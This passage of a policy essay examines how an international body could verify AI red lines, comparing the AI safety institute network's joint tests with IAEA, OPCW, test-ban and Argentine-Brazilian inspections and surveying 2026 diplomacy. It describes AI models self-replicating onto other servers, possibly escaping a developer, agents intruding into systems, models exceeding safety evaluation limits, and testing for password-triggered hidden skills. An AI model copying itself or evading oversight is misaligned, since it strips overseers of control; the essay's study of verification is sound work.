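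Developers had no formal chance to contest the results and little reason to want one, because the second report names its models but does not show which results belong to which, and the third does not name its models. That probably made cooperation easier, but outsiders cannot repeat a test without knowing which model was tested, which fits badly with the members' later commitment to reproducibility.

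The results of the joint tests also had no consequences. In all three exercises, the participants said that methods mattered more to them than scores, and they set no threshold that a model could fail. When Singapore raised its mathematics score by six points after talking to the other teams, it was only fixing a fault. If that change had moved a Chinese or American model over a red line, the developer's government would have asked who had persuaded Singapore to make it.

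The institutes also repeated tests independently less often than the phrase "joint testing" suggests. Three institutes tested the same model in the pilot, and Japan and Australia reran tests in one language each during the second exercise. For fraud and data leaks, Singapore ran the main tests, while most of the other institutes translated the tasks and labelled the results. This arrangement can reveal disagreements about scoring, but not a fault in Singapore's set-up that affected every result.

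Supporters of the Network can reply that common methods have to come before any inspection, and the pilot supports this argument. If inspectors had started work in 2024, they could have issued contradictory verdicts because of a token limit, and governments might have permanently stopped trusting them. The institutes instead found the problem in a test of school mathematics, where correcting it was uncontroversial.

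That is a good argument for doing the work in this order, but not for doing it this slowly. The first guidance came out 20 months after the pilot and does not cover agents, the subject of the most urgent red lines. The members could already rehearse more of an inspection without new legal powers. For example, three institutes could choose a downloadable model, agree on a threshold and a scoring rule, test the model separately, and submit sealed results before comparing them. They could then give the developer a month to reply.

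## How findings could become a verdict, and who would give it

Even a well-run rehearsal would end with scores and a developer's reply, and somebody would still have to decide whether the developer had broken a rule. Arms control has several ways of turning measurements into such a decision. The IAEA audits nuclear material, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has laboratories analyse samples. The nuclear test-ban organisation gives governments data and lets them judge, while Argentina and Brazil inspect each other.

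### The IAEA: stocks that have to add up

A country under IAEA inspection declares its nuclear material, and inspectors measure it to see whether the accounts balance:

opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock = material unaccounted for

A result well above the measurement error means that material is missing or the records are wrong. The figures can be very exact. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), a report on Iran dated 4 June, puts the country's stock of uranium enriched up to 60% at 440.9 kg in June 2025. The agency had verified 432.9 kg and estimated the rest. By the agency's standard, the whole stock is enough for ten nuclear weapons if Iran enriches it further.

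The method fails when inspectors cannot get in. Israel and the United States attacked Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, the agency withdrew its inspectors, and Iran suspended cooperation. A second round of attacks began on 28 February 2026, and over the next three months the inspectors visited only the Bushehr power plant. The agency does not know the exact location of one of Iran's declared enrichment plants. Satellite images showed activity at two others, but the agency could not confirm the activity's purpose without visiting, according to AP's *UN nuclear watchdog says it’s unable to verify whether Iran has suspended* (2026).

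In November 2026 the International Atomic Energy Agency was still "not able to conclude that there has been no diversion" of nuclear material, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*. An AI body would also need to be able to report an inconclusive finding, alongside "complies" and "does not comply". If a developer refuses to hand over its logs, inspectors have no proof of a violation, but they should not report that it complies.

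Nuclear-style accounting would work for chips, which inspectors can count, but not for models. Stealing 10 kg of uranium leaves the closing stock 10 kg short, but an employee can copy a model's weights onto a disk without removing the original file, so the accounts still balance. Uranium also leaves traces, and the International Atomic Energy Agency spent years investigating particles found at sites that Iran had not declared. Someone who trains a forbidden model and then destroys the disks may leave no trace.

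The IAEA's verdict comes from its Board of 35 governments, not from its inspectors. In June 2025 the Board considered the director general's report and found Iran in non-compliance. It voted to report Iran to the UN Security Council for that breach almost 15 months later. According to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*, 23 countries voted in favour, eight abstained, and Russia, China and Niger voted against. The sponsors said they wanted to "satisfy the Board’s obligation under the Statute" (UK government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026)). Iran's ambassador called the resolution a "political tool". In AFP's *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026), the analyst Ali Vaez calls it "an exercise in futility", because Russia and China can veto any action by the Council.

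### The OPCW: one sample, several laboratories

OPCW inspectors usually want to know whether a sample contains a banned or controlled chemical. They split each sample into eight parts, according to OPCW's *Sampling and Analysis*. The inspected country keeps one part, the inspectors use two on site, and five are available for other laboratories. If samples leave the site, the Chemical Weapons Convention requires at least two designated laboratories to analyse them.

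To earn and keep this status, a laboratory needs outside accreditation and must normally take part in a proficiency test every year. It must have scored at least two As and a B in its last three tests. The tests imitate real investigations. A scientist at Britain's designated laboratory says in Wired-Gov's *A quarter century of chemical weapons prevention* that her team has 15 days from opening the samples to reporting the results.

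In March 2026 the OPCW's list of designated laboratories included 29 laboratories in 24 countries, and four of the laboratories were suspended, according to *Status of Laboratories Designated for the Analysis of Authentic Environmental Samples* (OPCW, 2026). Going by the published grades, the suspended laboratories are in India, Japan, Poland and Romania. The United States, China and Russia each have two laboratories on the list, and Iran has one. Many are military laboratories. The OPCW does not reveal which laboratories worked on a particular case, according to its *Designated Laboratories*.

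Most of this would suit AI. Digital samples are better than chemical ones in some respects, because every copy of a model is identical, testing does not use it up, and two laboratories can prove they have the same model by comparing fingerprints of the weights. But each copy is itself dangerous, and unlike a sample of nerve agent, a stolen copy can easily be duplicated. The weights should therefore stay in one guarded place, and the laboratories should work on them there or through a controlled connection.

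A simple answer is the feature of chemical testing that carries over least well to AI. The OPCW identifies chemicals with a database of about 5,000 compounds, and a match is strong evidence that the compound is present. The ability to self-replicate has no such signature, so tests can only measure a success rate, which can differ between two competent laboratories. False positives worry chemists as well, and the OPCW warns that they undermine the credibility of its results and have far-reaching political consequences.

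### The test-ban organisation: data without a verdict

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 has never entered into force, because several countries that must ratify it, including the United States and China, have not. Its preparatory organisation in Vienna still runs about 300 stations that monitor for explosions underground, in the sea and in the atmosphere. Some collect radioactive particles and gases. Member states receive the data and a list of detected events, but under the treaty they make the final judgement on what each event was. The stations recorded each of North Korea's nuclear tests between 2006 and 2017, and governments drew their own conclusions.

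An AI body could work like this without a treaty in force. It could collect test results, incident reports and chip records, and give every member the same information without first holding a vote. Smaller countries would then depend less on what their allies chose to tell them.

However, an explosion shakes the ground whether or not the government responsible cooperates. A model copying itself between two servers sends out no comparable signal, so there is no data unless an operator hands over its logs or lets someone install a monitor. The data can also be dangerous, because the transcript of a successful cyberattack could help someone repeat it, whereas a seismic recording won't help anyone build a bomb.

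### Argentina and Brazil: neighbours as inspectors

Argentina and Brazil both had secretive nuclear programmes until the 1980s. In 1991 they founded a joint agency, ABACC, under which inspectors from each country check the other's sites. Each government appoints two of the four members of ABACC's governing commission. Most of the inspectors work for nuclear organisations at home and join ABACC's inspections when needed. The IAEA also inspects both countries and draws its own conclusions.

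The arrangement gives each side an incentive to behave reasonably, because its own sites are open to the other. The inspectors are also specialists who know what a plant should look like. A similar arrangement for AI would avoid the need to build a large international staff from nothing.

Protecting secrets would be harder. In 2004 Brazil refused to let IAEA inspectors see its centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. Under a compromise, Brazil hid most of the machinery but let inspectors check the material and the equipment around it. This was enough because the agency mainly needed to know how much uranium went in and came out. With an AI model, checking only inputs and outputs is black-box testing, which may miss a hidden ability. Argentina and Brazil had also decided to end their rivalry before they opened their sites, and their programmes were of broadly similar size. Two countries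 competing for the lead in AI may have neither advantage.

### Four jobs for the Network

The institutes could borrow from each of these models. The table shows what each job would involve.

| Job | What goes in | What happens | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing methods | Results of joint tests, the wording of a red line | Members agree on tasks, settings and scoring | A protocol for national regulators |
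| Repeating part of each other's tests | One institute's tasks, code and logs, and access to the model | Another institute reruns a random selection | A report on how far the results match |
| Accredited laboratories | A fingerprinted model and instructions from a treaty body | Two institutes run the whole test separately | Two laboratory reports for the treaty body |
| Reciprocal testing by rivals | One or more models from each country | Each country tests the other's models by the same protocol | Two reports that the governments exchange |

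Writing methods is closest to what the Network already does. An essay from the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, argues for a "federated network" of institutes that share tests, data and a common format for reporting incidents, without central control. It says this technical work can begin before governments reach a larger agreement. There is a good argument for writing methods first. OpenAI's blueprint for American law proposes a set of duties for developers, and the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects that these duties form a sequence with unstated prerequisites. One requirement it examines is that developers' reports be comparable, and reports are hard to compare until there is an agreed way to measure.

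This job cannot be done reliably across national borders. Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* points out that standards cannot determine who has to follow them, who inspects or what the penalties are. Most of the Network's members have no regulator with the power to demand access to a model. Two regulators could also apply the same protocol with different strictness, and nobody has settled whether a test in one country would count in another.

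Repeating part of a test would catch some of that. If a model's true success rate is 80%, an institute that repeats only 12 runs has less than a 1% chance of seeing five or fewer successes. A small repeat would expose a large error or an invented result, although it could not reliably distinguish 80% from 70%. The institutes could start now with downloadable models, but for closed models the second institute needs the developer's permission. If the second institute uses the first one's software, it may reproduce any faults in that software.

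Accreditation would require testing how well institutes evaluate AI models. The treaty body could prepare six models and secretly train some of them to have a harmless skill that appears only after a password, such as playing an obscure game well. The institutes would have to say which models had a hidden skill, which would test elicitation, the hardest part of the work. If the body decided by coin toss which models to train, an institute that guessed would have a 1 in 64 chance of getting all six right. The models without a hidden skill would show whether an institute raises false alarms.

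The main weakness is the small number of laboratories. A fair procedure would exclude institutes from the countries involved in a dispute. If the accused developer were American, the American centre would be excluded, and it is unclear whether any member besides AISI could fully test a frontier model. The OPCW's list also includes laboratories from countries that deeply distrust each other, while the Network has no Chinese or Russian member. The Network could help weaker laboratories as the OPCW does, by pairing them with stronger ones and exchanging staff, but this would take years.

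Reciprocal testing would include the two countries that matter most, the United States and China, and would need only their agreement. The Network could supply the protocol, and a third country's institute could watch both tests. But testers learn a great deal about a model by trying to break it, so each side would be teaching the other how to attack its models. The country with the better models would also reveal more than it learned. If the two reports conflicted, a commission with equal votes, like ABACC's, could deadlock.

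### A suspected breach, step by step

The accredited-laboratory version is the most complete of these, and a hypothetical case shows where it would run into difficulty. A treaty bans any model that can set up a working copy of itself in at least 1% of test runs conducted with its safeguards off and within a fixed token budget. The treaty body has a technical secretariat, a council of governments, a list of accredited laboratories that includes several Network institutes, and a register of fingerprints for all declared models.

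A hosting company in Country B finds a language model running on rented servers, and no customer admits to starting it. Its fingerprint matches an unreleased model from a developer in Country A. The model may have copied itself, but a hacker or an employee could have put it there.

Country B sends the evidence to the council and asks for clarification. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a country can ask for a special session of all members if its concern is still unresolved after 60 days, or sooner if it considers the matter urgent. Sixty days would be far too long to leave computer logs unprotected. Before anyone argues about testing, the secretariat should therefore demand that the developer preserve the model and its records.

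Country A has to grant access under the treaty, or use its own laws to obtain it. The rule for what happens if the council cannot agree matters a great deal. Under the chemical treaty, one country can demand a challenge inspection of another, and inspectors go unless three-quarters of the council votes to stop them within 12 hours. The test-ban treaty would require 30 of 51 council members to vote in favour of an inspection. The chemical rule is much better for AI, because a country with a few allies can't block the inspection. Even so, no country asked for a challenge inspection in the chemical treaty's first 17 years, so an easy procedure does not guarantee that governments will use it.

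The request also has to define what inspectors may examine. For a chemical site, the requested perimeter can be drawn on a map, and the Chemical Weapons Convention requires it to run at least 10 metres outside any building. The developer's model may run in several countries at once, so an AI request would have to specify the model's fingerprint, the computer accounts and the dates of the logs. If Country A refuses, the case goes to the council with the finding that the secretariat could not verify compliance.

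The secretariat picks two laboratories from countries other than A and B to run the tests. The developer may check their software for anything that could copy data out, much as a country may inspect chemical weapons inspectors' equipment on arrival. The model's weights stay in a guarded facility. The secretariat relays the laboratories' instructions so that the developer does not learn which laboratories they are.

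Each laboratory carries out 473 runs and flags the model if the model succeeds in more than one. With two laboratories, the error rates depend on how the treaty combines their results. The figures assume that all runs and both laboratories' errors are independent.

| Rule | Chance of clearing a model with a 1% rate | Chance of flagging a model with a 0.1% rate |
|---|---|---|
| One laboratory's flag is enough | 0.2% | 16% |
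| Both laboratories must flag the model | 10% | 0.7% |

The treaty could use both rules, so that one flag leads to more tests and two lead to a finding against the developer. The computing would be cheap by the standards of arms control. At the prices of the earlier self-replication and Zero Energy tests, 946 runs would cost between $8,000 and $160,000.

In this case, the model succeeds in 19 of 473 runs at one laboratory and never at the other. Chance cannot explain such a gap. The laboratories compare transcripts and find that the second laboratory's connection always timed out before the model finished copying its weights. The second laboratory repairs the fault, repeats the test with new tasks and gets 14 successes. Singapore made a similar correction in the Network's first joint test, but here the correction changes the result from a pass to a fail. The protocol has to say in advance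 who may correct a fault and how, or Country A will claim that the laboratories kept testing until they got the result they wanted.

The developer receives the findings and can test the same model itself. In its reply, it might argue that the laboratories used the wrong version, that they told the model to copy itself, or that the targets were unrealistically weak. It might also show that in several runs the model had installed another company's downloadable model instead of its own weights. That objection would be serious because the treaty bans self-copying, and the laboratories would have to remove those runs and count again. Under the chemical treaty, inspectors finish their report within 10 days, the inspected country's written comments go into an annex, and the file reaches the director general within 30 days of the inspection. An AI dispute about hundreds of transcripts would probably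 take longer.

**The technical finding.** Suppose the objection removes four successes from the first laboratory's total and three from the second's. The secretariat reports that the model with this fingerprint copied itself in 15 of 473 runs at one laboratory and 11 of 473 at the other, under the stated conditions. Both results are above the limit. The secretariat also reports that the developer's logs for two relevant days are missing, so it cannot tell how the copy reached Country B.

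The secretariat should keep these statements separate. The tests show that the model can do what the treaty forbids, but not that it escaped by itself, that the developer knew of the ability, or that Country A tried to conceal it. If inspectors disagree, the report can include their differing observations, as reports can under the chemical treaty.

The council then makes the political decision of whether Country A broke its obligations and what should follow. It might order the developer to withdraw the model, or accept that the developer made an honest mistake and has already fixed it. Governments have a proper role here, since they would bear the consequences of sanctions. But they may vote with their allies regardless of what the laboratories found.

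Delay is a bigger problem for AI than for uranium. In the experiment by Air and colleagues, self-replication went from rare to usual between models released nine months apart. If a council took 15 months to act, as the IAEA's Board did in referring Iran, the banned model might no longer be the most dangerous one. The treaty could require the developer to suspend the model as soon as both laboratories flag it and keep it suspended until the council votes to lift the suspension. That would give the laboratories real power, so countries would fight much harder over who runs them.

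### Can government laboratories check governments?

The main objection to using the institutes is that they belong to the home governments of the companies they would test and depend on those companies' goodwill. Both points are true, but the dependence on goodwill is the more serious problem.

Government laboratories can take part in a credible system. The OPCW relies on military laboratories in China, Russia, the United States and Iran, which have little independence from their governments. It doesn't need each laboratory to be neutral because it tests their skill, sends every sample to at least two of them, keeps the laboratories' identities secret and leaves part of the sample with the accused country. A laboratory that lied would risk being contradicted by another without knowing which one.

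But those laboratories don't need a chemical company's permission to receive a sample. An AI institute may worry that publishing an embarrassing result could lose it access to the developer's next model. Even without a threat, a tester may get used to giving developers the benefit of the doubt. Developers also try to influence what kind of institute examines them. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* urges the US government to strengthen the American centre and make it the main federal institution for frontier AI safety. This may well be good policy, but OpenAI is one of the companies the centre would examine.

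One proposal is to use testers from several countries. If British, Singaporean and Kenyan testers all read the same transcripts, it is harder for one government to bury a result. But mixed teams also expose secrets to more foreigners, and Iran's experience shows how much distrust that can create. After the United States offered $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear work, Iran said the reward could tempt IAEA inspectors to spy. The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* notes that military action has twice followed the agency's findings. Iran therefore has some reason to fear what others will do with inspection results, though it also has an obvious interest in keeping inspectors out. AI developers would have a similar fear about their commercial secrets, since an inspector could later work for a competitor.

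Rotation stops testers from growing too close to one company. It works for bank examiners because there are many of them. Far fewer people can bring out a frontier model's full ability, and some of the best have worked for the developers. A ban on testing a former employer would be sensible, but long waiting periods after every job could leave the body with no qualified testers. According to Biometric Update, the legal scholar Federico Fusco would also require evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest, which would rule out far fewer people.

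Published methods let outsiders check whether the testers treated everyone alike, but developers can train their models on published tasks. A treaty body could publish its scoring rules and cryptographic hashes of its secret tasks before a test, then release the tasks once it has replaced them. Anyone could then confirm that the body had not changed the tasks after seeing the results. It would have to keep a few tasks secret permanently, such as those involving dangerous biology.

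Independent funding would help most with the ordinary pressures on an institute. The IAEA and the OPCW get most of their regular budgets from fixed contributions that every member owes, so no country pays for a particular inspection. A large contributor can still pay late, and a treaty body with a few hundred staff would soon be affected. Secure funding also would not give inspectors a right of entry. The IAEA still cannot say where Iran's uranium is, even though it has a budget, trained inspectors and a binding agreement with the country.

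## Whether governments and developers would accept inspection

Iran at least signed an agreement that obliges it to admit inspectors, but no government has accepted a comparable duty for AI. In the autumn of 2026, governments and companies announced several agreements and promises about frontier AI. These would give a verifier the following:

| Date | Document or meeting | Who took part or signed | What it offers a verifier |
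|---|---|---|---|
| 21 September | Call for Control of Frontier AI Models | Leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission | Support for exploring an institution that enables verification |
| 25–26 September | Statements after the US–China summit | United States, China | Talks and a channel for reporting incidents |
| September | White House accord | Six companies | A promise to work with an outside auditor or evaluator |
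| 9 November | Paris Call | Six countries, ten AI companies | Some independent testing, with published results |
| 19 November | Trump–Xi meeting in Shenzhen | United States, China | "Joint guardrails", with no details yet |

### The countries asking for an inspectorate

Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched the Call for Control at the UN in New York. Støre compared their proposed institution to the IAEA, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026).

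In the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), leaders ask UN members only to "explore creating an international institution" that could, among other things, "enable verification". It could do so by publishing test methods or training national inspectors, without sending its own staff into data centres.

The leaders are firmer with companies, demanding "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and enough access for qualified evaluators to assess the risks. But only governments can make testing mandatory, and the leaders did not promise laws to do so. The Call is not binding and, as Hindustan Times points out, does not specify the capability thresholds at which governments would meet.

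Five of the Network's ten members were represented among the first signatories: Australia, Canada, the EU, Kenya and Singapore. The United States and Britain, which have the two best-documented testing bodies, were not.

Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said the risks cross borders, so "effective safeguards will require international cooperation" (The Straits Times, *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*). The signatories also want an international body for a more practical reason. They ask for countries in every region to have access to "trusted evaluation", which most of them can't currently get for the best closed models.

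These governments give up little by agreeing to inspection, because the inspectors would mostly examine other countries' companies. Their support could still help fund and staff a verification body, but it is weak evidence of how a government would react if inspectors wanted to see its own leading developer's unreleased model.

### What the Paris Call adds

On 9 November, the French president, Emmanuel Macron, held a video meeting with about 50 political leaders, company executives and researchers. Only five of the eight other countries whose leaders took part signed the resulting Paris Call with France: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway. Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone did not sign, and neither did the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, who also took part. Arab48's *مخاوف من فقدان السيطرة على الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026) notes that the EU had no official representative,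 although it has the strongest legal powers over AI models.

According to Arab48, the signatories agreed to

- develop a common framework for assessing and managing risks;
- publish evaluation results in a standard format, leaving out sensitive information;
- share warnings about serious incidents, especially cyberattacks and loss of control.

Developers are also supposed to disclose their models' abilities, limits and known risks, support independent evaluations and develop ways to shut a model down.

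The published results would go into a public directory, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). The directory could help a verifier if each entry included the prompts, tools and token budget. Scores alone could mislead people, since the Network's first joint test showed how much such settings matter.

The shutdown promise also matters for red lines, since an order to suspend a model is useless if the developer cannot shut it down. But one signatory, the French developer Mistral, has released downloadable models and cannot switch off other people's copies.

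Macron's office gave no timetable for these commitments and no penalties for breaking them. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), which helped organise the Global Call, says the text lacks effective enforcement. That criticism is fair. BetaKit describes the companies' commitment as permitting "some independent testing", which a developer could satisfy by inviting one evaluator to run one narrow test. A public promise still gives critics something specific to hold a company to.

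Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, supported more exchanges on risk assessment and mentioned the expertise of Japan's institute. According to Libnanews, she also stressed that states could take different approaches to monitoring models. That position fits the Network, whose members share methods and apply them as they like, but it would be harder to reconcile with an inspectorate that held every country to the same rule.

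### The United States: inspection by Americans

The US government already has American models examined before release, provided the examiners are American. Dylan Welch, in the German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety*, calls this review only "nominally" voluntary. The White House accord adds an outside auditor for the companies that signed it, and the government's new task force expects developers to report security incidents. None of these measures allows foreign inspectors, and in September the White House tried to keep new models away from even Britain's AISI.

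At the Asia-Pacific leaders' meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November, President Donald Trump said that the United States opposed global regulation that could control AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

The next day, Trump told reporters in Washington that he and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, would "do some joint guardrails, the two of us". He did not say what the guardrails would be or when the two governments would negotiate them. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) describes this as a new move for a president who has insisted that regulation would help China win the AI race.

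The two positions are compatible if Trump is willing to make a deal with one rival but not to join a system that many countries run. Reciprocal testing would then have a better chance than a UN inspectorate, because it needs only the two governments' consent.

Trump also said that he would not let American companies build data centres abroad. If he enforces this, other governments will not be able to inspect new American data centres under their own laws, and an inspector would need the US government's permission for each one.

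### China: cooperation without being held back

China's regulators can examine AI services offered to the public at home, but China is not a member of the Network and did not sign the Call for Control or the Paris Call. Xi told Trump in Shenzhen that the two countries should cooperate to "ensure that AI remains under human control", in the words of the state news agency Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

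Beijing's main reservation concerns its position in the AI race. Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, report that it has objected to measures that could restrict its ability to catch up. George Chen of The Asia Group, an American advisory firm, told them that China sees the United States' "zero sum" attitude as the main problem.

American chip policy gives China a reason to distrust inspection. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on advanced chips, including those in overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. Verification proposals often start with a register of chips and their owners, and American officials could use such a register to learn which restricted chips had reached China. An international body could keep the entries confidential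 and tell other governments only the totals, but China would have to trust it to do so.

Some Chinese experts are open to verification and helped write the Safe AI Forum's November paper on how China and the United States could check each other's frontier AI. Beijing also has a practical reason to be interested, because a Chinese model has misbehaved as well as American ones. Welch lists Moonshot's Kimi K3 among the models that acted outside the limits of their safety evaluations in 2026.

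### The dialogue and the incident channel

In Beijing in May 2026, Trump and Xi discussed an official AI dialogue but did not set one up. On 20 September, Bessent met the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, in New York and proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. After their summit in Washington that week, Trump and Xi announced a dialogue and a communication channel for incidents.

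The American and Chinese governments described the deal in nearly the same words, as quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The Americans called it the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, while the Chinese called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The difference in names is harmless, but differences over terms such as "incident" could matter more. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asks whether the word means a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash. Neither government has said publicly who will staff the channel or what happens after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

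As a reason for caution, Lim and Kok note that US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts in 1999 after American planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake. Supporters reply that a communication channel requires little trust. Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University in Beijing, told Lim and Kok that the two sides only have to acknowledge that they share vulnerabilities.

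The channel could also make both governments want verification. If an American company's agents broke into a Chinese power company during a test, Washington could alert Beijing and explain that it was an accident, but Beijing would have only Washington's word for it. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack needed OpenAI's internal logs to learn why the agents acted as they did. China would want similar evidence, so the two governments would have to decide what records to share and who could examine them. The developer would also have to tell its own government quickly. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, sees the lack of private-sector involvement as a gap in the plan.

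The next exchange was due in November. Bessent had expected the two sides to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", which is close to what the Network's members do with one another. Trump and Xi met on 19 November, but it is unclear whether the dialogue held a separate session or whether anyone compared test methods. The Chinese account includes a promise of more cooperation on AI, and The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports no major breakthrough.

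Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. This was the most specific result and the closest the two countries came to a red line in 2026. It extends their 2024 understanding about nuclear weapons.

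It is also hard for a technical body to check because it limits use. The word "major" is open to dispute, and Xinhua's phrase about human control is much broader than what Bessent described.

### What developers have signed

The leading American developers have asked for more international oversight than their government has. In June 2026, OpenAI joined Anthropic in calling for an international AI watchdog, according to Gizmodo. In July, employees of several developers asked the US government to support an international effort to build technical and governance tools for pacing AI development, but they did not ask any company to slow down yet. Tyler Johnston, who runs the Midas Project, a watchdog group, told Fortune (2026) that such agreement was striking in an industry with "many bitter rivalries".

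Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral and the Canadian company Cohere signed the Paris Call, but Google and Meta did not. BetaKit counts ten AI companies among the signatories, while Libnanews mentions seven that took part.

The companies can support a watchdog in general more easily than they can accept its demands, and none has offered an international body a standing right to enter its premises. Their existing arrangements with evaluators suggest where they would resist. Anthropic withholds the architecture of its models from METR, and OpenAI limits which employees its evaluators can talk to. An inspector checking a limit on development would probably want both kinds of access.

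Developers may have mixed motives for supporting an inspectorate. A developer that worries about the danger would want its competitors to face the same checks. A large developer can also afford inspections more easily than a small one, so strict rules might protect its position. A company seeking that protection would also try to shape the tests. In September, Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for developing frontier models and OpenAI published its own safety proposals, both before governments had agreed on any rules.

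### The UN and Britain

Guterres welcomed the Call for Control on the day of its launch and encouraged safety institutes to work with the UN's scientific panel on AI, according to WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026). In November, he called for a framework within a year, on the same day that the UN and the government of Barbados hosted a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. He wants the framework to include every country, according to Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026).

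Many of those countries care at least as much about access to AI as about controlling it. The day before the summit, the UN panel published a brief on how countries can benefit from AI without building frontier models. According to Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026), the brief describes how they can use existing systems, adapt open models or build smaller ones for particular tasks.

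A UN agreement on inspection might have to offer countries something in return, such as computing power, training or early access to test results. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty similarly promised help with peaceful nuclear energy to countries that gave up nuclear weapons. Such an offer could attract most UN members, but it would do little to persuade the United States or China, which already have the technology.

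Britain wants to pursue the subject through the G20, the group of large economies it will chair in 2027. At the Paris meeting its prime minister, Andy Burnham, offered AISI's expertise and said he would put AI at the forefront of the discussions. His government links cooperation on risk to benefits such as new treatments for cancer and dementia.

The G20 has an advantage over the Network because it includes China. It could ask several institutes, including a Chinese one, to test the same downloadable model and compare results. But the G20 makes declarations by consensus and has no inspectors, so it would be better suited to starting such a project than to enforcing a red line.

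### Reasons to refuse, and the replies

Inspection creates a risk of spying, because inspectors learn things that a rival would pay for. On 8 September, three US agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models by training on their output, a practice called distillation. China called the accusation groundless. Distillation requires only the text a model produces, so even testing without access to the weights carries some risk. The 946 runs in the hypothetical treaty case would process about 69 billion tokens if each were as long as a typical GPT-6.2 Astra run on Zero Energy.

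A treaty could reduce that risk by using precautions proposed for audits, such as guarded facilities and redacted reports. A rival can already query a public model as a customer, so inspection would mainly add risk for unreleased models and internal records.

Governments may also worry that inspection could lead to military attack, since attacks on Iran's nuclear sites followed inspectors' findings. This is a weak reason to refuse to disclose the location of large data centres, because satellites can find them anyway.

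A government may object on grounds of sovereignty to foreigners having any authority over its companies. However, the United States and China both let international inspectors into their chemical plants as members of the Chemical Weapons Convention. They kept control by negotiating the rules before they joined. Inspectors could also work through each country's own authorities, as long as the treaty said what would happen if those authorities refused to cooperate.

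The comparison is limited because members of the Chemical Weapons Convention have promised to give up the weapons it bans, whereas both governments see advanced AI as a source of future power. Inspectors at a chemical plant also don't usually need to see the country's most valuable technology.

**Losing the lead.** Bessent says American companies need to stay ahead because their lead is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Under a fixed ceiling on capability, Chinese developers could catch up. Two Chinese open models were only four to seven months behind at hacking, so a ceiling at the present frontier might remove the American lead in about that time. China fears instead that limits on chips or training would preserve that lead.

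Inspection would also take time. If a developer with a four-month lead had to wait a month for a verdict, it would lose a quarter of that lead. Inspectors could avoid much of the delay by working alongside the developer's own testers before release.

A better reply is to choose red lines that don't affect who wins. Neither government has an obvious use for a model that copies itself onto other people's computers without permission, but intelligence agencies want to be good at hacking. Governments may therefore accept inspections for self-replication sooner than for hacking, although the institutes have better tests for hacking.

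A country may fear that its rivals will run the inspectorate. China could point to the American centre's stated aim of using the Network to "counter authoritarian influence". The United States could object that China would have a vote in a UN body and a veto on the Security Council. Companies may have the same worry about tests that a competitor helped to design.

The precautions in the hypothetical treaty, such as keeping the laboratories' identities secret, would make it harder for one country to control the technical findings, but they would not stop governments from voting with their allies on how to respond. This objection is therefore the hardest to answer.

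All four arguments are stronger while verifiers cannot reliably find a small secret project. A government that opened its laboratories would take on the risks of inspection without knowing whether its rival was hiding a secret project. If each side began by submitting one declared model for testing, the government would get less reassurance but would also risk much less.

### The end of 2026

The Global Call for AI Red Lines (2025) called for an international agreement on red lines by the end of 2026. By early December, governments had neither reached an agreement nor begun formal negotiations. They had not settled on a list of forbidden capabilities, a test for any of them or a body to do the testing. Even if they meet Guterres's new target, they will be almost a year late, and a framework for managing risk might not include red lines or inspections.

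During the year, twenty-two serving leaders asked UN members to explore an institution that could enable verification, and two leading developers called for an international watchdog. The American and Chinese governments, which had no official AI dialogue in the spring, agreed to create one. These are steps towards negotiations, but none of them commits a government to admitting inspectors.

Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, told AFP before the Shenzhen meeting that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". He also thought Trump found it easier to approve talks because he was confident in the American lead. If so, a Chinese breakthrough could make Trump less willing to continue them. Trump and Xi could explain what they mean by guardrails when the G20 leaders meet in Miami in December.
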